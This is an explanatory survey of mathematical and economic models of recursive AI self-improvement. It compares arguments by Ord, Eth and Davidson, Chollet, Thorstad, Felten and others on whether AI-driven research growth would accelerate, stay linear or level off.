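If C stays constant, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is greater than β (λ/β > 1). In that case, the extra research labour from each improvement outweighs the greater difficulty of finding the next one. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings take only about 15 times as long as the first. If β is raised to 0.75, each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer than the last, and growth keeps slowing but never stops. The table shows the total time needed, counting the first doubling as one unit.

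| | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 50 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| λ = β (exponential) | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 | 16.7 | 63.9 | 1,643 |

Growth can accelerate without being fast. If the first doubling took six months, A would become infinite after about seven and a half years in the accelerating case. The first thousandfold gain would take 3.7 years, compared with five years under exponential growth.

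Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β in this model, while many others use it for λ/β. The two cases above have r values of 1.1 and 0.85 under Ord's definition, and 1.2 and 0.8 under the other. Growth accelerates when r is above 1 under either definition, but using a value from one in the other gives the wrong speed.

### How narrow the balance is

Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, exponential growth requires λ and β to be exactly equal. This is a precise version of Yudkowsky's claim that growth should either flatline or blow up. Predicting a blow-up does not require the formula to hold exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that capability becomes infinite by a calculable date if its growth rate is at least as large as its current level raised to some power above 1.

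Steady growth may be less improbable than economists imply when they call the balanced case a knife-edge. Ord points out that it looks unlikely partly because the model assumes a power of A and then treats the exponent as if it could be any number. Nobody knows whether progress in AI follows such a formula. Exponents near the balanced value also produce growth that looks steady for a long time. In the accelerating case in the table, the doubling time halves only after ten doublings, by which point A has risen a thousandfold. People could also deliberately hold growth near the balance by restricting research when growth seemed too fast and relaxing the rules when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

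A more basic limitation is that A measures efficiency. In the model, better software means more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and distinguishes it from the growth in intelligence that Good had in mind. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful. This is reasonable if the rest of the model is right, but the model could overestimate growth if research needs something that extra AI researchers cannot supply, such as more computers for experiments.

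Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, relax the assumption that twice the efficiency always means twice the research labour. They separate the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities from the effect of those capabilities on research, and measure each as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. Growth accelerates if

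(direct effect of A on dA/dt) + (effect of A on capabilities) × (effect of capabilities on dA/dt) > 1

In the simpler model, these terms are 1 − β, 1 and λ, which gives the same condition as before. The loop's product is small if either link is weak, even when the other is strong. The elasticities may also change as A rises, so growth could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. They argue that Good was wrong to think one would certainly follow once machines could design better machines.

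### An explosion in software alone

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that an intelligence explosion might not require better hardware. Sceptics have often doubted that AI systems could get better hardware fast enough, since chips take years to design and manufacture. Software improvements can take effect immediately on existing computers. Eth and Davidson define software as everything in an AI system apart from the hardware, including its training methods, its data and the programs that let it use tools. They ask what would happen if AI systems could do every part of AI research while the stock of hardware stayed fixed.

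Research would speed up at first because there would be many more researchers. Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a company that can train a leading model can then run many copies on the same computers. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that it could run hundreds of thousands, and they expected the number to rise to many millions within a few years. They acknowledged that the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, so that even ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. This gap would shrink as efficiency improved. They assumed that efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that the extra labour could cut the doubling time to a month or two.

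To explain whether progress would then keep accelerating, they imagine an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same computers can run two such systems. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two systems take three months. If the one after that needs 18, four systems take four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes one and a half months. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last, and all later doublings would happen within eight months of the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed for each doubling rises more slowly than the number of systems writing them.

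Software progress could be rapid even if each doubling took longer than the last. With λ/β = 0.7, no duplicated effort and a first doubling that took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in roughly ten months. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in leading systems in 2025, including gains from new hardware, but it would happen when AI could already run its own research. With λ/β = 3, the next four doublings would instead take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

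They accept that λ/β must eventually fall to zero, since any fixed set of computers can do only so much. But they see no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability, because humans were probably only the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Their best guess for λ/β with fixed hardware is between about 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both fizzles and explosions.

The first major objection Eth and Davidson consider is that limited computing power could hold back progress. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and past progress in software came while their computing power was growing every year. If that growth drove the progress, millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed number of computers might achieve little. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3,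 anyone with a laptop could run experiments on that scale. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With abundant labour, AI researchers could check every experiment for bugs before running it, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing power.

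These answers make it plausible that research would continue on fixed hardware, but they don't establish that it would accelerate. Reducing the computing power each experiment needs helps only if the experiments worth running don't grow at the same rate, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Eth and Davidson suggest that growing computing power may have kept providing easy discoveries by making larger models possible. With fixed hardware, easy discoveries could run out sooner than they have in the past.

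The other objection is that training a leading model takes months, however many researchers there are. Eth and Davidson reply that AI systems could improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for instance, a two-month run could take a third as long and still leave a tenfold gain for building a more capable model. They think training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, because runs could approach zero length if each were somewhat shorter than the last. But runs can get shorter every time without approaching zero. If successive runs took 60, 45, 37.5 and 33.75 days and the pattern continued, they would never fall below 30 days. Training time would stop mattering only if runs kept shrinking towards zero, which is harder because each later run must also produce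 a more capable system.

Eth and Davidson concluded that a software intelligence explosion was "at least decently likely" under these conditions, but that nobody could be confident either way. They expected hardware to keep improving in practice, which would make an explosion of some kind more likely.

### Expectations in 2026

In September 2026, the argument gained much more prominent supporters. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their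 reasoning.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. They think automation is well under way, and cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development done with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Even if efficiency improved only at its current pace, this automated workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

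They argue that extra labour could matter because progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. This suggests that labour matters, but a tenfold increase in researchers or their speed might not accelerate progress dramatically. A company that lost nine-tenths of its researchers might leave many of its computers idle, while one with ten times as many would have them competing for the same machines.

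They estimate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that AI does all the research, that λ/β stays at the estimated values of 1.2 to 1.9, and that no other bottleneck appears. But they call the evidence on computing power mixed, and write that a software explosion appears impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress, and no data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate. In fields such as biology, AI systems may also have to wait for slow and expensive results from the physical world. They conclude that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion exists and fits the evidence, not that an explosion will happen.

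Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI self-improvement would sustain itself only if each extra point on one common index of AI capability raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual gain per point at about 9 per cent since companies introduced AI agents that write code, though they think it has been rising. If they are right, AI is speeding up its own development, but not yet enough to make growth accelerate by itself.

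Some forecasters expect that to change soon. The AI Futures Project titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he had earlier rejected the idea that AI systems building on their own intelligence would solve every scientific problem within days, because running experiments and building hardware take time, and laws and habits limit how quickly people adopt new technology.

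## The case that self-improvement would be linear or level off

In the summary of his 2017 essay, Chollet wrote that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice" and "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement". Linear and sigmoidal improvement are separate claims and need different evidence. If growth were linear from the start, each doubling of capability would take twice as long as the one before. Sigmoidal growth could be exponential or faster until it neared its ceiling. Growth could also slow to less than an exponential rate without ever reaching a ceiling, a possibility Chollet's summary leaves out. Chollet argues for linear growth from the history of science. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find supports growth that slows without stopping, and physical limits support a ceiling.

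### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet argued that self-improvement is common and has never caused an explosion. Better manufacturing robots can build better manufacturing robots, and a larger empire can pay for a larger army. Civilisation is his main example, because books, mathematics and computers all help people design better tools. He concluded that civilisation has been improving itself in this way for a long time, that its progress has been roughly linear, and that adding better brains would not change this pattern.

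Chollet developed the argument in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, part of which appears in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. Science produced computers and the internet, which made scientists more productive. Yet Chollet said science uses exponentially more people and computing power to produce output that grows linearly. The numbers of papers and patents do grow exponentially, but he regards them as measures of effort, since they rise with the number of people doing research.

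Chollet measured scientific output using work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, in which experts judged the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. By Chollet's account, the amount of significant discovery per year stayed flat in every field, so the total grew linearly. He seems to have meant a 2018 survey by Nielsen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, in which scientists chose the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries. Such choices can rank discoveries without measuring how much knowledge each one added.

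Chollet gave several reasons why progress gets harder. The first people in a field make the easy discoveries. Their successors study for longer before they can contribute, specialise more narrowly, and spend more time keeping up with one another. They also need costlier equipment, because earlier researchers have already done the cheap experiments. Whenever one part of the system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. He called the combined effect "exponential friction".

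Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, replied that several of these obstacles come from human brains, which stayed the same while the tools improved. Every new scientist has to learn the field from scratch, whereas an AI system could copy its knowledge to its successors. People also combine their efforts badly. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people coordinating online. But faster study and better communication would not make experiments cheaper, so this reply covers only some of the obstacles.

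Chollet also wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast but had only ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times as fast. If the computers sped up a thousandfold and the researchers did not, he guessed it would be at most five times as fast. These are guesses, but they illustrate how progress could speed up greatly even if bottlenecks wasted 95 per cent of a gain in thinking speed.

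The two also disagree about whether past progress has been linear. Yudkowsky called that an odd description of the past 10,000 years and pointed to the growth of the world economy. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the entrepreneur Flo Crivello added that output per person has also risen exponentially over the past 500 years, so population growth alone cannot explain the economy's growth. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blamed human bureaucracies, but gave no evidence that they are the main cause.

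Exponential growth in the economy and linear growth in significant discoveries can both be real. If experts judge a discovery by how much it changed its field, equally significant discoveries may be more like equal percentage gains than equal amounts of knowledge. Let S be the accumulated significance of all discoveries and L the research effort. Chollet's account then amounts to

dS/dt = δ L e^(−cS)

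where δ is the productivity of research at the start and c is how quickly difficulty rises. If L grows exponentially, S grows in a straight line. Now let T = e^S, a level of technology that rises by the same percentage with each unit of significance. T grows exponentially over the same history, and its equation is the one Charles Jones used, with λ = 1 and β = c.

Past linear growth in S therefore does not imply that S would grow linearly if AI systems supplied the effort. Suppose each unit of progress added a fixed number of AI researchers. Difficulty would soon grow faster than the number of researchers, and S would grow only about as fast as the logarithm of time. But if each unit of progress multiplied the number of AI researchers by more than it multiplied the difficulty, S would accelerate. It would grow linearly only if the two factors were equal.

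Chollet also suggested to Fridman that spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear, because researchers expect linear progress. If spending fell, easy discoveries would be left until somebody stepped in to make them. This weakens the forecast further, because past linear progress would then partly reflect how much effort society chose to make, and would be a poor guide to what happens when effort suddenly multiplies. Chollet accepted that any problem-solving process can be accelerated, and described his argument as an intuition rather than a proof.

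### Falling research productivity

The best evidence that progress gets harder comes from economists. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defined research productivity as the percentage growth of some output divided by the number of researchers working on it. The paper estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that pay rises would not count as extra effort.

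Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which means research productivity halved roughly every ten years. In farming, research effort on maize and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew no faster. In medicine, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. According to Nintil, a blog on science and economics, a later study by Böing and Hünermund found the same pattern outside the United States.

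Thorstad cites a still steeper fall in the productivity of drug research. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Stricter testing rules explain some of that fall, so it is weaker evidence than the chip figures that ideas are getting harder to find.

Whether progress gets harder also depends on how it is measured. *Should-Read*, a post on the economics blog Equitable Growth, questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark. By Thorstad's figures, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. The first doubling added 3,500 transistors and the last added 57 billion, about 16 million times as many. Measured by transistors added, chip researchers became vastly more productive. Percentages are the right measure of what it takes to sustain exponential growth, and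 by that measure output did grow exponentially for half a century. The chip figures therefore support Chollet's claim that progress gets harder, but not his claim that output is linear.

Output can grow exponentially while research productivity falls, because the growth rate is the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. If productivity halves every ten years while the number of researchers doubles, the growth rate does not change. Without the extra researchers, growth would slow. If the chip industry had kept its 1971 workforce, and if Jones's equation holds with no duplicated effort, transistor density would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of about three-million-fold. By then it would have been doubling every 7.8 years instead of every two. It would still have been growing, because falling productivity alone does not create a ceiling.

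The outcome could be very different if the technology supplied its own researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while the research effort needed to sustain that pace doubled about four times, so λ/β was roughly 5. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated even as each researcher achieved less. This was not a realistic possibility, because chips did not design their successors and denser chips do not build factories. But it shows that falling research productivity, even on the scale Bloom and colleagues found, does not rule out an explosion.

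### Felten's logarithm

The computer scientist Edward Felten, in a 2018 blog post for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, proposed a model in which self-improvement barely accelerates. He observed that computing power had grown exponentially for decades while the benefits people wanted from it, such as better health, improved much more slowly. Chess programs had gained skill linearly on the Elo scale even though both their computers and their algorithms had improved exponentially. If designing machines were like this, a machine's output as a designer would rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I:

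dI/dt = k log I

After a long time T, intelligence I is then roughly proportional to T log T. To see why, suppose I is close to T log T. The logarithm of T log T is log T plus the much smaller log log T, and T log T grows at a rate of log T + 1. For large T, both sides of the equation are therefore close to log T, apart from the constant k.

The table compares three curves that start at an intelligence of 10 and initially gain 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) units a year. The units are arbitrary.

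| | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 39 | 430 | 4,339 |
| Felten's model | 24 | 171 | 1,240 |
| Exponential | 10 | 20 | 30 |

A machine with an intelligence of 10,000 improves only four times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10, so its percentage growth rate is 250 times lower. In this model, percentage growth slows but intelligence has no ceiling, and over any period that matters its growth looks much like a straight line.

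The result depends on the logarithm, and the chess analogy is a weak reason for choosing it. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the straight line comes partly from the scale. The model also requires the input and output to be the same quantity, whereas in chess the input is computing power and the output is playing skill. Felten acknowledged that nobody knows whether machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible based on his study of computational complexity, which concerns how much more a program can achieve with more computing resources. He put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, since Good had claimed that one would "unquestionably" follow.

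Felten also ruled out faster-than-exponential growth because growth rates cannot become infinite, but such growth could slow down long before they did.

### Thorstad's case against the growth claim

Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they predict, though he does not argue that one is impossible. The advocates expect acceleration to continue until machines far exceed people. For some, this means a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human, and Chalmers considered one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles within 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks these claims are implausible enough at the outset to need very strong evidence.

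He gives four more reasons for doubt: ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow growth, physical resources run out, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

He compares the search for new ideas to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and even a better angler is left with the harder ones. He grants that some of the difficulty comes from having to handle a large body of knowledge, which AI systems would do better than people. But he argues that the rest comes from the problems themselves, and that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

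The implicit reply in Eth and Davidson's model is that research effort also multiplies over those cycles. Thorstad notes that several models predicting explosive growth, including an earlier one by Davidson, already assume falling research productivity. His point is a bigger problem for Chalmers, whose argument requires proportional gains to continue through many generations of machines. Thorstad objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and cannot show what happens later. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers.

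Bostrom's model assumed that recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement, falls in proportion as intelligence rises. He supported this by supposing that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort behind this doubling, known as Moore's law, rose 18-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing.

The correction is right, but the conclusion does not follow for hardware. Eighteen times the effort was adding about three million times as many transistors to each chip, so the effort per added transistor fell greatly, though less than Bostrom supposed. His equation would still give hyperbolic growth with these figures if intelligence rose in proportion to transistor counts.

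Thorstad's argument also depends on his claim that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. If it did, the growth in transistor counts from 1972 to 2022 would mean that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent, which few people would accept. He also cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs. This is good evidence that more hardware alone does not produce proportional gains on familiar measures. But many of these measures have the same problem as Elo, and some have a fixed maximum, so no system could improve on them exponentially for long. The survey also does not measure how much a better AI system speeds up AI research, which determines whether self-improvement accelerates.

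### Bottlenecks and limiting factors

A bottleneck can limit the speed of research without limiting how far it eventually goes. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest cannot. Even if the nine-tenths took no time, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow part might be mining materials, building factories or supplying electricity. If such a bottleneck held research to ten times today's pace, research would stop accelerating, but capability could keep rising.

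Yudkowsky replied to Chollet's version of this objection that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy is still growing exponentially and did not run out of wheat in 1200. History is good evidence for his argument over long periods, but weaker evidence for an explosion lasting months, because the substitutes that kept the economy growing often took decades or centuries to develop.

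Physical limits are a better argument for a ceiling. Thorstad notes that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and that each new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chollet gave Fridman the example of a device whose engine produces more acceleration the more it is already accelerating. Air resistance would hold it to some top speed, and without the air it would meet another limit, such as the speed of light. The example supports levelling off rather than linear growth. It also shows how far a limit can move when one bottleneck disappears, since light travels nearly 900,000 times as fast as sound.

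The software engineer Steve Newman argues in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023) that every feedback loop eventually meets a limiting factor. For example, teachers train other teachers, but the quality of education doesn't rise at a runaway pace. Smartphone sales grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when most people who wanted a smartphone had one. Newman expects AI to follow an S-curve, or more likely a series of them, in which each new method brings rapid progress for a time. A series of S-curves need not level off overall if new methods keep arriving.

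He also explains how a loop can fail to take off. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in a process that is 3 per cent more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year and needs more than 16 years to recover its investment, so the savings cannot pay for ever more research. But the result depends on scale, and a company that spent $1 billion a year on widgets would save $30 million a year from the same process and recover its investment in two months. Software improvements are especially easy to spread because a company can apply one to every copy of its AI system.

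Newman estimates that automating half the tasks in AI research would be like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90 per cent would be like having ten times as many. Automating all of them might be like having a hundred times as many. He doubts that progress would speed up as much, because the researchers would share a limited supply of computing power and the remaining improvements would be harder to find. Once AI reaches human level, he can imagine progress doubling for several years, or merely continuing at its existing pace for longer. For AI well above human level, he finds either rapid acceleration or a slowdown conceivable.

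He proposed comparing improvements in AI with the growth of research spending to tell which is coming. If progress continued only because spending rose exponentially, he would count that as evidence against a take-off, since spending must eventually level off. But by this test, decades of progress in the chip industry would also have counted against a take-off, even though λ/β was about 5. The test can show that progress depends on rising investment while people do the research, but not what would happen once AI systems did it themselves.

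## How feedback delays and ceilings change the growth curve

Self-improvement could begin as an exponential, speed up, settle into a faster exponential and finally level off, so neither "exponential" nor "sigmoidal" would describe the whole process. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord works out when this would happen. His answer depends mainly on the generation time, which is how long one full turn of the self-improvement loop takes.

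### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the usual model, where dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, super-exponential growth is always singular. To test other cases, Ord writes dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive, and adds up the time the climb takes. At speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

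t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If capability A grows at rate f(A), the time it takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting level to infinity, provided that integral is finite. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral is 1, so capability becomes infinite at time 1. For f(A) = A, with the same start, reaching level A takes time log A, which has no upper limit, so growth is exponential and capability never becomes infinite.

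The function f(A) = A log A lies between these two. The time needed to reach A now depends on log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but still has no limit. The solution is

A = A₀^(e^t)

This is doubly exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Starting from 2, A reaches 168 at t = 2 and about 27 quadrillion at t = 4. An ordinary exponential with the same starting value and initial growth rate reaches 8 and 32 at those times.

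Such an equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of A, because they learned a little from one another. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil already preferred this equation because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that few functions fall between exponential and singular growth, and that duplicated work or rising difficulty could easily push a real process out of that range. The range is much wider when improvements take time to feed back.

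### Generation time

In a differential equation, every improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a better AI system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are too short to notice, but the steps in AI development can last for months.

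Suppose each generation of AI adds the square of its capability, so that A_(n+1) = A_n + A_n². Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each generation takes a year, capability never becomes infinite, because only finitely many generations occur before any given date and each adds a finite amount. But the doubling time shrinks towards zero, from about 67 days in the fourth year to about 34 in the fifth. A forecaster who looked only at the doubling time could wrongly conclude that capability would become infinite by a particular date.

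Growth in steps is singular only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite total, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, and the improvements add up without limit. Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) grows without limit, so growth is never singular, however large the improvements. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and adding just 1/n to capability in the nth generation is enough for a singularity.

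The second case also shows that singular growth can be slow for decades. After a trillion trillion generations, about 43 years in, capability would have risen by only 56 units. The infinite point would still be more than half a century away, and almost all the growth would come in the last instant before it. A doubly exponential process with no infinite point could be far more dangerous over any period that people care about.

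### Solomonoff's model and a floor

Ray Solomonoff proposed a simple model of shrinking generation times in 1985. As Ord describes it, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. AI researchers then take over, and each doubling makes them think twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so computing speed becomes infinite after 4 years.

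The result changes if each generation has a minimum length, perhaps because factories take time to build. The table shows computing speed as a multiple of its starting level.

| Shortest possible generation | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4 | infinite | – | – |
| 1 month | 4 | 64 | 262,144 | about 1.1 billion |
| 6 months | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
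| 2 years | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Once generations reach the minimum, growth becomes an ordinary exponential. With a one-month minimum, that exponential still multiplies computing speed by 4,096 every year.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed need not double with each generation to become infinite in a finite time. If machines of the nth generation were n² times as fast as the first, and the first generation took two years, speed would become infinite after about 3.3 years. If they were only n times as fast, speed would never become infinite, but it would still grow roughly exponentially, reaching about 80 times its starting level after ten years and 12,000 times after twenty.

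Solomonoff's model assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thinking. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling for computer chips took more work than the last. If the work grew at the rate they measured, the model would reach infinity in about 4.7 years instead of 4. The assumption that only thinking takes time is much less secure, because faster researchers would not make concrete set faster or shorten the months a new chip spends in a factory.

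### Delays in the economic model

A minimum generation time rules out singular growth, but growth settles into an exponential only if each generation improves capability by the same percentage. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) take the economists' model, in which growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1, and add a fixed delay before better software enlarges the AI research workforce. They prove that any delay, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite. If λ/β is above 1, the percentage improvement is not constant across generations, and growth is doubly exponential.

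The paper's illustrative example uses a λ/β of about 1.39 and an initial pace equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, capability rises about 26-fold in the first year and becomes infinite after 16.7 months. Solving the paper's equation numerically with a three-month delay gives a rise of about fivefold after one year, 50-fold after two years and 5,000-fold after three. The delay therefore adds a good deal of time early on, when people might still intervene, but growth keeps accelerating.

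Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover systems with an additional, instant feedback loop. This is the most important gap in the case against singular growth, because AI development contains many loops of different lengths. In Ord's examples, replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, improving a model's initial training takes months, and redesigning the software around a model takes seconds. He thinks the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if the rest of the system stayed the same.

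That seems likely for an agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions, but other fast loops may have more room to improve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, distinguishes improvements to an AI system's design from improvements to its stock of reusable data, such as proofs, software tools and notes. A model can use a new proof or tool immediately, without retraining. Ord's argument doesn't settle the empirical question of how far such a stock could raise a fixed model's ability.

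### Kinds of ceiling

Self-improvement could also run into a limit on capability itself. Ord lists six kinds:

- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, and could still lose a game in which the other side had an overwhelming advantage.
- **Physical resources.** The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
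- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may use its computing power much less well than some other design would.
- **Training data.** Nobody has recorded much of what people know, especially things that are hard to put into words.
- **The starting system.** Weaknesses in the first self-improving AI could halt the process before it reached any of the other limits.

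A ceiling set by the starting system might be only slightly above human ability, while one set by the solar system's resources could be vastly higher. A forecast that growth will level off is therefore of little use without some idea of which ceiling comes first.

Nor does levelling off have to be gentle. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows hyperbolically, with a first doubling that takes about nine months, under a ceiling of 1,000. With

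dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/1000)

and k = 0.693, capability takes about 17 months to reach half the ceiling and only three more days to reach 99 per cent of it. The curve is S-shaped, but its middle is almost vertical. Someone who lived through it would hardly be comforted to learn that the growth had been sigmoidal.

Limits can also apply to the speed of growth. A maximum gain per year would turn the curve into a straight line, and a maximum percentage gain would turn it into an exponential. Ord expects a minimum generation time to impose the second kind of limit, which leads him to suggest four phases:

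1. Capability grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers.
2. AI systems take over more of the research and generation times fall, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

On this account, people who predict exponential, super-exponential and sigmoidal growth could each be right about part of the same history. But this sequence is only one possibility. The third phase occurs only if each generation brings the same percentage gain, and Li and colleagues' equation shows how growth could keep accelerating after generation times stopped falling. If a ceiling came early, growth might skip the third phase and go straight from speeding up to slowing down.

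Ord also warns that even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the growth curve unchanged could be dangerous, because AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research, companies' deliberation and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would also give people less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

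### A threshold for amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines a delay and a ceiling in one model. He measures capability by the logarithm of how much cheaper AI has made a fixed set of research tasks, and asks whether a small gain in capability would grow or fade as it passed round the loop. The answer depends on

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. R resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, in that small gains grow from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. With no delay and constant values, R equals λ/β.

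In this model, more staff or computers would speed up research without changing R, so progress could be fast while R is below 1, or slow for some time after R passes 1. Once R is above 1, the delay limits how quickly gains can grow. With R = 2 and a six-month delay, a small lead could at most double every six months, however much a company spent.

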